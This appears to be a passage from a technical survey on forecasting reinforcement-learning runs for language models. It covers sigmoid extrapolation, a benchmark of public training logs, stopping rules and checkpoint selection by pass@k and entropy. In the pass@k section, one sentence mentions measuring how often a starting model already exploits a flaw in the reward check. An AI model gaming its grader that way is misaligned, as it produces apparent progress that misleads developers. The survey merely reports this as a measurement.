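A forecaster can also compare the end of the prefix with the fitted midpoint. In the three tests above, the prefix ended at 3.1, 4.6 and 3.8 times the midpoint. In the two-curve example, it ends at 1.2 times the midpoint of one curve and 0.9 times that of the other, so the forecaster could tell from either fit that the prefix is too short. About three midpoints is therefore a reasonable minimum for trusting an asymptote, but this is a rule of thumb drawn from a few runs. The exponent also affects how much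 of the gain the prefix covers. At three midpoints, a curve with B = 1.92 has made 89% of its gain, but one with B = 1.09 has made only 77%.

### Tests by other groups

The experiments by Khatri and colleagues relied mostly on one set of mathematics problems. Soon after their paper appeared, the Interconnects newsletter article *How to scale RL* (2025) said it was essential to reproduce the trends on different training data. Several groups have since fitted similar curves to other models and data, though they used different measures and usually much shorter runs.

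Tan and colleagues tested the shortest prefix by step count. They fitted their S-shaped curve to the first 30 training steps, which used 15,360 problems, or 29% of the data. For models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the extended curves closely matched measurements from the rest of the run. This result is more notable because the training software presented the problems from easiest to hardest, so the prefix contained only the easier ones.

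However, a model can make much of its improvement within the first thirty steps, even when they are a small part of the training schedule. The fitted midpoints lay between about 3,600 and 5,900 problems, so the prefix ended at 2.6 to 4.3 times the midpoint, much as in the tests of Khatri and colleagues. Interconnects notes that models often make about 80% of their accuracy gain in the first few steps.

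Under the simpler law of Tan and colleagues, with slopes fitted to early steps, failures on held-out problems fall by a further 6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for the 72-billion-parameter model between step 30 and the end of training. From failure rates of roughly 0.7 and 0.45, these are drops of about 4 and 6 percentage points. The standard deviation between repeated runs of these models was about 1.5 points, so a correct forecast would have been clearly better than assuming the failure rate stayed at its step-30 value.

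The reported fit quality is less informative. Tan and colleagues give an R² of 0.995 for the curves fitted to the first 30 steps. They report the same value for all five model sizes, which suggests that they calculated it once on the pooled data. If so, most of the variation is between small and large models, whose average failure rates range from 0.86 to 0.44. With that much variation, an R² of 0.995 is compatible with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. That accuracy is useful, but an R² so close to 1 can make it look better than it is. The runs also made only one pass through the data, so they can't test the forecast of a later plateau.

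Two other papers used longer prefixes. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted sigmoids to the first 71% of each run's measurements on average and checked them on the remaining 29%. The procedure first removes outliers, and the split can vary with how each run converged, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Some unstable runs didn't follow a sigmoid, so the paper takes the best score observed within the budget or before the collapse as their ceiling. This is a sensible way to describe a finished run, but it doesn't help forecast one that is still in progress.

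*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted the same formula to training in which synthetic problems help a model prove a fixed set of theorems. The fits remained stable after removing the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, or a random half of the points, and the asymptote varied by 1.1%. But the curve shows the cumulative solve rate, the share of training problems that the model has solved at least once. This rate can't fall, even if the model gets worse, so it is smoother than a pass rate. The paper treats the fitted curves as an additional measure, not as a substitute for long runs.

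Cheng and colleagues come closest to an independent replication, with a different model (from the Qwen3 family), different training problems and standard GRPO. They extended both runs from step 200 to step 350 to check the sigmoid and the log-linear law. The 150 extra steps almost doubled the GPU-hours because answers grew longer. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they tested the forecasts on public benchmarks: MATH500 and two years of AIME for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, and ACPBench for planning.

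They found the forecasts reliable for mathematics and for the average of all five benchmarks, but less so for programming and planning. The table shows the two laws' predictions for step 350, calculated from the published coefficients for fits against training steps. All scores are percentages.

| Run and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Sigmoid at step 350 | Log-linear at step 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
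| Mathematics only: MATH500 | 87.4 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Mathematics only: AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.0 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics only: AIME 2025 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| Mathematics only: LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| Mathematics only: ACPBench | 66.1 | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Mathematics and code: MATH500 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Mathematics and code: AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 54.9 |
| Mathematics and code: AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
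| Mathematics and code: LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Mathematics and code: ACPBench | 72.1 | 73.7 | 78.6 |

For the mathematics-only run, the two laws' forecasts never differ by more than 3 points, and the averages of each law's five forecasts are only 0.3 points apart. The run's closer match to the log-linear forecast is therefore weak evidence for that law.

The run that also included programming problems distinguishes the log-linear law from the sigmoid more clearly. The log-linear law predicted 9 points more than the sigmoid on AIME 2024 and 5 more on ACPBench, and it increasingly overestimated the scores as training went on. The sigmoid tracked the late scores better on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench. The prefix used for fitting in this run ended at 2.7 or more times the fitted midpoint on every benchmark. In the mathematics-only run, it ended at about the midpoint for MATH500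 and 1.5 times the midpoint for ACPBench, while the fitted midpoint for LiveCodeBench was about 20,000 steps, far outside the data.

The sigmoid's success is limited in the same way as in Khatri and colleagues' longest test. All five of its forecasts for the mixed run are within 2.5 points of the score the run had already reached at step 200. The sigmoid correctly showed that the run was levelling off, which is useful to know before paying for more training, but using the last score as the forecast would have led to the same decision.

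### Held-out pass rate and benchmark scores

Most developers care more about performance on benchmarks or in real use than on held-out prompts from the training source, but the held-out pass rate is easier to forecast. That pass rate can diverge from benchmark or real-world performance, in which case a correct forecast of one is misleading about the other.

The clearest case is the small-batch runs, whose benchmark scores stalled early while the held-out pass rate kept rising. Khatri and colleagues didn't see this stall with larger batches, and the run with the largest batches had much higher benchmark scores at every stage. A forecaster who extended a small-batch run's held-out curve would have correctly predicted further progress on the held-out prompts, but the benchmark scores would not have followed.

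Part of the reason is that training acts directly on problems like the held-out ones. A benchmark score also depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other material, and this can change during a run or differ between recipes. Khatri and colleagues observed that the two measures were correlated overall. They also report that larger batches, fewer truncated answers, longer token limits and larger models seemed to help benchmark performance in particular. A single held-out curve does not show these effects.

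The held-out curve is less informative about benchmarks that are further from the training data. Tan and colleagues trained only on mathematics and saw steady improvement on held-out problems and smaller gains on other mathematics tests. Scores for programming and science stayed nearly flat, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In the mathematics-only run of Cheng and colleagues, the MATH500 score rose from 75.5% to 87.4% over 200 steps, while the score on a software tool-use test fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one failure they examined, the trained model made the correct tool call, then simulated further interaction and repeated the call, which the grader marked as wrong.

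Benchmarks are also noisier. Cheng and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, 960 in all, so the standard error from sampling can be as large as 0.016, four times the maximum for the held-out set of Khatri and colleagues. More sampling reduces this error but not the weight of each problem. One newly solved problem moves the score by about 3.3 points on a set of 30, compared with 0.1 points on a set of 1,000. The curve for a small benchmark therefore contains steps and pauses that have little to do with the overall trend, and one of them can cause a fit to a short prefix to predict a plateau too early.

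Averaging over more tasks smooths out these steps. *EdgeBench* (2026) shows this in a different setting, where five models learn from the environments of 134 tasks over 12 hours. The error of a log-sigmoid fit decreased as the average included more tasks. For every model, a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the average with a typical error of less than 1 point. Those 6.5 hours are again slightly more than half of the total, and the result applies to the average, not to any single task.

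An average can be predictable even when its parts aren't, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Cheng and colleagues note that the average of their five benchmarks followed a smoother path than some of the individual scores, so a good fit to the average doesn't show that each benchmark is predictable. A developer who needs a particular benchmark score should test the forecast on that benchmark in earlier runs of a similar recipe. The held-out curve can still show whether the model is improving on the training distribution, but the benchmark forecast needs its own, wider range.

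## Choosing which runs to stop and which to continue

A developer comparing several recipes seldom has enough compute to train all of them to the end. Training each one for a while and keeping only the run with the highest pass rate can discard a recipe that starts slowly but would have finished ahead. Larger batches and longer answers, two of the most useful changes that Khatri and colleagues tested, both start slowly and finish ahead.

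### Early leaders that lose

The table gives held-out pass rates calculated from the fitted curves, again assuming a starting pass rate of 0.20.

| GPU-hours | Standard recipe (A = 0.610) | Batch size 2,048 (A = 0.645) | Token limit of about 32,000 (A = 0.645) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.489 | 0.268 | 0.255 |
| 8,000 | 0.569 | 0.365 | 0.353 |
| 16,000 | 0.598 | 0.492 | 0.494 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.583 | 0.591 |
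| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.614 | 0.620 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.638 |

At 8,000 GPU-hours the standard recipe leads by more than 20 percentage points, but the run with longer answers overtakes it at about 40,000 GPU-hours and the run with larger batches at about 45,000. With a starting pass rate of 0.30, they overtake it at about 35,000 and 38,000. These two runs trail at first partly because longer answers take longer to generate and larger batches use more compute per update, so they complete fewer updates in the same number of GPU-hours.

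The crossing points are approximate because they come from fitted curves, but Khatri and colleagues saw both reversals in the actual runs. A developer who stopped the large-batch run because of its low early pass rate would also have lost the run that was already ahead on benchmarks.

Their rule is to compare asymptotes first and steepness second. A change that raises the asymptote A is worth adopting even if it slows the run down, and B and C_mid matter only between recipes with similar asymptotes. For example, computing the model's output layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, which was enough to justify the change. The variants that each undid one choice in the finished recipe had nearly equal asymptotes, so they compared those by exponent. They kept their loss function because its exponent was 2.01, against 1.77 for the alternative. The output-layer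 result is less certain than the loss-function result because it comes from much shorter runs.

The rule suits a developer who will eventually train to the plateau. With a fixed budget of 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe is the better choice because it finishes 10 points ahead despite its lower asymptote. Recipes are best compared by their predicted pass rates at the planned budget. The asymptote is a good substitute only when that budget is several times the midpoint.

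### A benchmark of public training runs

Khatri and colleagues compared recipes under controlled conditions and measured them all in the same way. A developer reading an ordinary log has less information. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such logs can be forecast. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real public runs. These include 150 runs each of pretraining (in which a model first learns to predict text), fine-tuning on worked answers, and reinforcement learning. The other 232 are community runs of mixed types from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

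The forecaster receives the first 20% of a run's planned budget, together with the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts of the training code. It then predicts the logged quantity at 30%, 40% and so on up to 100% of the budget, giving a median and a range each time. The benchmark scores the median. For reinforcement learning, the logged quantity is usually the training reward, and the runs come from more than 20 research projects with different algorithms and reward scales. The benchmark includes only runs that completed at least 98% of their budget, so the scores don't cover abandoned runs.

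Because reward scales differ, Zhao and colleagues use the skill score, which compares each forecast's error with the error from repeating the last observed value. Suppose two runs both had a reward of 0.40 at the end of the prefix and stayed at 0.60 afterwards. Repeating the last value gives an error of 0.20 for each. A forecaster who predicts 0.55 for the first run and 0.90 for the second has errors of 0.05 and 0.30, which are 0.25 and 1.5 times the error from repeating the last value. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios, or 1 − √(0.25 × 1.5) = 0.39.

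The forecaster's improvement over repetition looks smaller when the errors are added up. Its total error is 0.35, against 0.40 for repetition, a reduction of 12.5%. With the geometric mean, halving the error on one run cancels out doubling it on another, and a run with a large reward scale can't dominate. But a good geometric mean can hide a few large misses, and one is enough to lead a researcher to stop the wrong run.

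### Results on reward curves

The table lists skill scores for 133 of the 150 reinforcement-learning runs. In the other 17, the logged value never changed after the prefix, so the ratio is undefined. LC-PFN is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves to predict the rest of a partial curve.

| Forecaster | Curve only | Curve, settings, description and code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
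| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| LC-PFN | 0.13 | not applicable |
| Power law | 0.04 | not applicable |

LC-PFN was the best curve fitter in the main comparison, but it was barely better than repeating the last value, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.24. A simple exponential curve did about as well, scoring 0.14. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, had an interval of 0.33 to 0.51. On the smoother loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the gap was much smaller, with the best language model scoring 0.66 and LC-PFN scoring 0.62. The comparison doesn't include the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues, so the low scores for curve fitters aren't a direct test of it.

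Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly because it predicted that rewards would keep improving. In 49% of its forecasts, the predicted rewards went outside the range the run ever reached. This tendency helped on a group of 30 runs whose rewards did keep rising, where the other models predicted too little improvement.

Zhao and colleagues credit the description and code with Claude Opus 5's gain from 0.33 to 0.43, which is about a third of its lead over the best curve fitter. The gain was largest when the prefix was misleading, for example because the learning rate was still increasing. However, the second column also adds the numerical settings, and the benchmark has no reward-curve results for the settings alone. In a separate check on 200 runs that held the curve and settings fixed, neither the description nor the code helped consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing on reward curves, and the two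 Gemini models did worse with the extra material. The evidence that context helped some models is therefore stronger than the evidence that reading the code did.

A run's description is more useful when it includes a change that the curve can't yet show. Zhao and colleagues pretrained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of training, which was all the predictors could see of the curve. When told about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in it. Picking the run with the lower loss at the 20% point was right 46% of the time. These were pretraining runs, but reinforcement-learning runs have scheduled changes too, such as the doubling of the maximum answer length during R1-Zero's training.

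Learning from past runs worked well for loss curves and poorly for rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to forecast from public logs. The larger one matched the best general model on loss curves, but none of them beat repeating the last observed value on the reinforcement-learning test. Without descriptions, the 9-billion-parameter model's skill on rewards fell from −0.08 to −0.64 when its training data grew from 918 runs to 8,727. Most of the added runs were pretraining runs, which may have taught it to expect the wrong curve shape. A forecaster trained later reached 0.22 on rewards, but only on development runs, not on the test set.

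On the community runs, Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 and LC-PFN's to 0.07. The drop was concentrated in the 92 reinforcement-learning runs, where the three language models with a separate score did about as well as repeating the last value. Sparse logging explains much of the drop. A stretch of 2% of the budget typically contained 7 logged points in community runs and 59 in the others. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the denser logs to match and added similar noise, the best possible smooth curve fitted in hindsight became almost as inaccurate as on the community runs. A developer who wants to forecast runs should log them often, which adds little overhead for the training reward.

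### From forecasts to decisions

A forecast error shared by all the runs doesn't change their ranking, so Zhao and colleagues also replayed the choice of which runs to continue. They took groups of at least four comparable runs, looked at the first 20% of each, and continued only those with the best forecasts. If m of n runs continue, this uses 0.2 + 0.8 × m/n of the compute needed to train them all fully. Continuing one run out of ten uses 28%.

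In pretraining, this saved a lot of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run from each of 10 groups, which contained 85 runs in total. On average, the final loss of its pick exceeded the best in the group by no more than 1% of the group's range. Keeping the runs that were currently in the lead worked as well only if a quarter of the runs continued in one project and half in the other. Compared with that rule, the forecasts cut the training budget by 33.5% and 42.6% in the two projects.

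In reinforcement learning and in fine-tuning on worked answers, language-model forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead. The early ranking may already be close to the final one, or neither method may predict the final ranking well. Either way, a developer who looks at reward curves after 20% of the budget has no evidence yet that adding a language model's forecast would improve the choice. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

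### Why half of a stable run is easier to extend

Khatri and colleagues extrapolated their long runs closely, but their task was very different, which is why their results seem to conflict with these. In their main long-run tests, the prefix extended to at least three times the midpoint. For the standard recipe and a budget of 16,000 GPU-hours, the first 20% ends at 3,200 GPU-hours, which is only 1.3 times the midpoint and too early to determine the asymptote.

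The benchmark contains evidence that a longer prefix helps. On 90 reinforcement-learning questions, LC-PFN's skill rose from 0.17 with 20% of the run to 0.41 with 50%. (Part of this gain may come from seeing a later last value, if the benchmark still used the value at 20% as its point of comparison, as it did in its main test of prefix length.) Leaving out the earliest part of the curve, as Khatri and colleagues recommend, raised the skill of a combination of simple formulas from −0.37 to 0.20. Neither the longer prefix nor leaving out the earliest part helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

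Noise is another difference, since the benchmark mostly uses training rewards rather than held-out pass rates. In its example of a reinforcement-learning run, the noise during the prefix is as large as the trend. Averaging repeated runs can reveal a regular trend beneath the noise. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) trained three small models on grade-school mathematics problems with either 4 or 16 answers per prompt, and found that a smooth S-shaped curve fitted the average over repeated runs. The number of answers changed the noise but not the average curve, which a developer with only one run can't see.

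The two tests also define success differently. When a run has almost levelled off, there is little left to predict, so a forecast can be accurate in percentage points and still have little skill. Such a forecast is often good enough for deciding whether to stop, because the developer only needs to know that little improvement remains.

### Stopping a single run

Someone with only one run has to decide whether it will improve enough to justify the remaining compute. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) report in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training* that training beyond roughly 70 to 80% of an epoch (one pass through the training prompts) brings negligible gains. Their evidence comes from one set of mathematics problems and four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They stored the models' weights at reduced precision and used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices and needs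 far less memory than changing all the weights. An earlier paper on the same four models, *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), describes a set-up that fits on one GPU, with 8 answers per prompt.

The advice to stop at 70 to 80% of an epoch doesn't match the reward curves. In both papers the reward rises slowly over the first 10% of the run, quickly until about 20%, and hardly at all afterwards. In the formula that Nimmaturi and colleagues fitted, the reward has made 99% of its rise by 22% of the run, so they recommend stopping at 20 or 30%. The figure of 70 to 80% also appears in Ghosh and colleagues as the share of the total gain made before the plateau, which they place early in a single epoch. A developer who follows the papers could stop at 20% or at 80% of an epoch, a fourfold difference in compute.

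Ghosh and colleagues also give a stopping rule that doesn't depend on epochs. Training stops when

(r_now − r_earlier) / (r_now − r_start) ≤ δ

where each r is an average reward, r_earlier is the value k steps ago, and δ is a small threshold. If the reward started at 0.20, was 0.49 k steps ago and is 0.50 now, the ratio is 0.01/0.30, or 3.3%. With δ = 5%, the run would stop. The rule tolerates a slow start, because the denominator is then small as well. Ghosh and colleagues call k critical but don't test particular values, and they list building such a rule into training as an open problem.

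The choice of k matters a lot in the standard recipe of Khatri and colleagues. If δ is 1% and there is no noise, the rule with k = 100 steps, or about 150 GPU-hours, stops the run at about 5,500 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 0.534, and it would have risen another 6 percentage points by 16,000 GPU-hours. With k = 1,000 steps, the ratio is still about 5% at 8,000 GPU-hours, so the run continues. A short window makes almost any mature run look finished, because improvement that is steady per doubling of compute gets slower per step as the run goes on.

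Stopping within the first epoch would have been even worse, because by the end of that epoch, about 1,500 GPU-hours into the run, the fitted curve of the standard recipe has made only 27% of its gain. An epoch is also an arbitrary unit, because adding more prompts of the same kind makes it longer without changing how the model learns from the first ones. The advice to stop within an epoch is therefore most plausible for runs like those it was based on, which used small models, LoRA and a single set of prompts. Following it would probably end a run too soon if the recipe is known to improve over many epochs, uses large batches or long answers, or includes a scheduled change later.

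Some small runs level off early. In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026), three GRPO runs raised average validation accuracy from 21.4% to 25.0% in 150 steps, and to only 25.4% after another 150. Stopping halfway would have saved half the compute and lost 0.4 points of accuracy. But only 44% of the groups of eight answers contained any difference in reward in the first 50 steps, and only 40% did in the last 50. A group with identical rewards provides no signal, and when most groups are like this, a plateau may reflect the choice of prompts more than the limit of the model. A developer then has good reason to stop the run, but should consider different prompts before giving up on the model.

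The decision to stop a run should be based on its held-out score. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to adjust industrial controllers and found that the training reward and the score on 200 fixed validation cases diverged. It kept the model from step 100 instead of the final one, and warns against choosing a model by training reward alone. Saving the model at regular intervals makes it possible to return to an earlier version, so stopping too late wastes compute but doesn't lose the best one.

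### Deciding with an uncertain asymptote

A fitted asymptote is rarely precise enough early on to be the only basis for stopping or continuing a run. The following procedure instead uses the range of curves that fit the data.

1. Choose the budget at which the runs should be compared, and forecast the held-out pass rate at that budget.
2. For each run, keep every asymptote whose best curve fits about as well as the best overall. The lowest and highest predictions at the chosen budget form the run's range. When the aim is to choose a recipe for later use, widen the range by 0.02 on each side, since a repeat of the same recipe would differ by chance. When the aim is to pick the best of these particular models, leave this out.
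3. Stop a run if the top of its range is below the bottom of a rival's. With a single run, stop if even the top of the range would be too small an improvement to justify the remaining compute.
4. If the ranges overlap, continue both runs and check again, ideally until each has passed about three times its fitted midpoint. If there is compute for only one, keep the current leader, unless the other run has larger batches, longer answers or another feature that is known to slow the start.
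5. Save everything needed to resume a stopped run, including the state of the optimizer (the part of the software that computes the weight updates).

When the standard recipe has used 3,000 of its planned 16,000 GPU-hours, asymptotes from 0.61 to 0.70 fit about equally well. The predictions range from 0.598 to 0.669, or from 0.578 to 0.689 with the margin. If a rival recipe that is further along has a range of 0.64 to 0.68, the two overlap and both should continue. At 8,000 GPU-hours, only asymptotes from about 0.61 to 0.63 still fit the standard recipe. Its range with the margin is 0.578 to 0.630, entirely below the rival's, so the developer can stop the standard run and save the remaining 8,000 GPU-hours.

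## Predicting from the starting model, its entropy and its weights

Extrapolating a reward curve works only once a run is well under way, but developers make many decisions before then. A developer may have a dozen candidate starting models and only enough compute to run reinforcement learning on one. Measuring the candidates can narrow the choice before any training. Once a run has begun, its policy entropy and the model's weights provide evidence that the reward curve doesn't.

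### Why the best-scoring starting model can finish behind

Most recipes put supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, before reinforcement learning. Developers save several versions of the model (checkpoints) during supervised fine-tuning and usually start reinforcement learning from the most accurate one. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on hundreds of models, using over a million GPU-hours, and found two common ways it fails. Training on the same worked answers for up to eight epochs gave higher accuracy than training for two, but visibly worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest worked answers also raised accuracy quickly, but the resulting models gained much less from reinforcement learning.

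Accuracy can mislead because it averages over problems. Suppose two models each have a pass rate of 50% on 100 problems. The first solves every problem half the time, while the second always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. GRPO trains on score differences within a group of rollouts. With groups of 16, almost every group from the first model contains both correct and wrong answers, but the second model's rollouts on any given problem all score the same and provide no signal. Pass@64 separates the two models, because in 64 attempts the first solves practically every problem and the second still solves only half.

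To estimate pass@k, Kang and colleagues sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The formula gives the probability that k answers drawn from the n include at least one correct one. With n = 256 and only 4 correct answers, the ordinary pass rate is 1.6%, but pass@64 is 69%. The same samples can also show how often the starting model already exploits a flaw in the check.

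Their other predictor is generalization loss, which is the loss on worked answers the model hasn't trained on. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each next token of those answers. This loss rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples, even if its accuracy on benchmarks is still improving.

For the main comparison, Kang and colleagues used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral NeMo with 12 billion. In one set of experiments they varied the number of worked answers and epochs, and in the other they varied which answers they included, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection. They then trained each model with GRPO for three epochs, which took up to five days. The final score was the best accuracy from at least four such runs, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives Spearman correlations between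 the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| What varied | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not applicable | 0.98 |

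Held-out loss doesn't apply when the models were trained on different selections of examples, because it then also reflects how closely each selection resembles the validation set.

Predicting final accuracy is harder than ranking candidates and, unlike ranking, requires some finished reinforcement-learning runs. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the models and tested it on the other half. When the number of examples and epochs varied, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation in final accuracy for Llama, compared with 57% for pass@1. For Mistral, pass@64 explained only 57%, and this figure varied widely depending on which half was randomly chosen for fitting. Held-out loss explained 79% for Mistral.

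The high correlations come from models whose final results differed enough to rank. With Qwen3-4B, checkpoints from very different supervised fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy after reinforcement learning, so Kang and colleagues left this model out of the comparison. A developer working with a similar model would gain little from ranking its checkpoints.

Pass@k also works as a rough guide for models that haven't had supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k on test problems before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. They report a rising trend but no correlation coefficient. These checkpoints are also easier to rank than similar ones would be, because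 they differ widely in ability. The earliest one that benefited from reinforcement learning had seen only 4 billion tokens and solved about 2% of the grade-school problems.

A high starting score doesn't imply a large gain. When Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same data as a smaller one, the larger model scored higher on competition problems before and after reinforcement learning but didn't improve more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain. Reinforcement learning can also raise pass@k above its starting value. On grade-school problems, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but slightly lowered pass@32 when applied after supervised fine-tuning.

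Developers may also want to predict which problems a model will get better at during a run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares predictors of the gain on each problem and finds that the best is the gain of an existing checkpoint trained from the same base model in another family of runs. This checkpoint's gains correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for another. A larger model's pass rates had correlations of 0.38 and 0.22, and signals computed from the base model also did worse than the existing checkpoint. Even a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation between problems, so this method is better for choosing a set of promising prompts than for predicting the result on any one of them.

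### What the first steps add

The comparison by Kang and colleagues uses only measurements taken before reinforcement learning. Its rank correlations are above 0.9, so measurements from the first steps of a run would add little to the prediction. But pass@64 doesn't always distinguish good starting models from bad ones.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The pass rates in the table are averages over the seeds, while the entropy values come from one seed.

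| Epochs | Pass@1 before | Entropy before | Fall in entropy, steps 10 to 150 | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.249 | 24% | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 44% | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.137 | 56% | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.192 | 28% | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 64% | 0.481 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before GRPO finished last. Across all seeds, the rank correlation between pass@1 before GRPO and peak pass@10 was −0.75. Pass@64 differed too little between checkpoints to predict the outcome, ranging only from 0.897 to 0.932. Higher entropy before GRPO was associated with better results, with a rank correlation of +0.69. Aphale and Liu's explanation is that a model with low entropy tends to write nearly the same answer eight times, so more of its groups have identical scores.

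They also calculate when the signal becomes scarce. With 8 rollouts per prompt, more than half of the groups are entirely wrong once the pass rate falls below 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or 0.083. All five checkpoints started well above that threshold, so a developer couldn't have used it to reject any of them in advance. In one of the runs from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, the pass rate fell to 0.020 by step 200, at which point about 85% of the groups would be entirely wrong. (The calculation treats all problems as equally hard. Real sets contain some easier problems, which keep providing a signal for longer.)

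Aphale and Liu propose checking entropy before the run and then watching how fast it falls during the first 150 steps. In the table, the second check adds nothing to the ranking, because the size of the fall puts the five checkpoints in the same order as the entropy before GRPO. Both measures wrongly place the 3.8-epoch checkpoint second. The proposed cut-off of 0.18 also passes that checkpoint and flags the 1.9-epoch one, which finished second.

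The early pass rates were more useful. At the first evaluation, after 50 of the 400 steps, the checkpoints with less supervised fine-tuning were already ahead, which was the correct ranking and the opposite of the one pass@1 had given. In one seed, pass@10 at that point was 0.748 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 0.527 for the 5.8-epoch one.

The relation between entropy and outcome didn't hold for a second model. Four checkpoints of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B all reached a peak pass@10 between 0.861 and 0.891, and the one with the highest starting entropy had the lowest peak. With differences this small, the order may be due to chance. Even for the Qwen model, the size of the effect depends on the evaluation. In a separate evaluation after training, with 128 answers per problem, pass@10 was 0.597 for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch one, a gap of 0.044, compared with 0.325 between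 their peaks.

Some problems become visible only during reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model started reinforcement learning from checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of supervised fine-tuning. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, although the epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 one. During reinforcement learning, the epoch-16 model also had about five times as large a mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the rollout software and the training software, which pass rates don't measure. The paper recommends choosing the starting checkpoint by pass@k and rollout length instead of pass@1 alone.

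Chance limits how well any measurement of the starting model can predict the outcome. Bansal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice on the checkpoint from 4 billion tokens of pretraining, with different random seeds. One run improved substantially on grade-school mathematics, while the other hardly improved in pass@1 and got worse in pass@32. Their training rewards were nearly identical, so following that curve for longer wouldn't have helped to tell them apart. Their validation rewards diverged midway through training, and the worse run reached only 10%, all of it from the reward for correct formatting. Checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards didn't show this sensitivity to the seed. Bansal and colleagues use the successful seeds in their main results, so their trend between pass@k before and after training leaves out such failures.

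Measurements of the starting model should predict short runs best, because training has little time to change how the models rank. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents prepare models that then all go through the same five-hour reinforcement-learning stage. The stage has only 88 to 273 updates at a low learning rate and mostly teaches the answer format, so the final score largely reflects the model that the agent submitted.

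### Entropy and the implied ceiling

During most runs, entropy falls as accuracy rises. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the relation with the formula

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. At that point the model always chooses the same next token, and training has no alternatives left to select from. A model with entropy H can still gain a × (exp(H) − 1). For a given a, this gain is larger when the starting entropy is higher.

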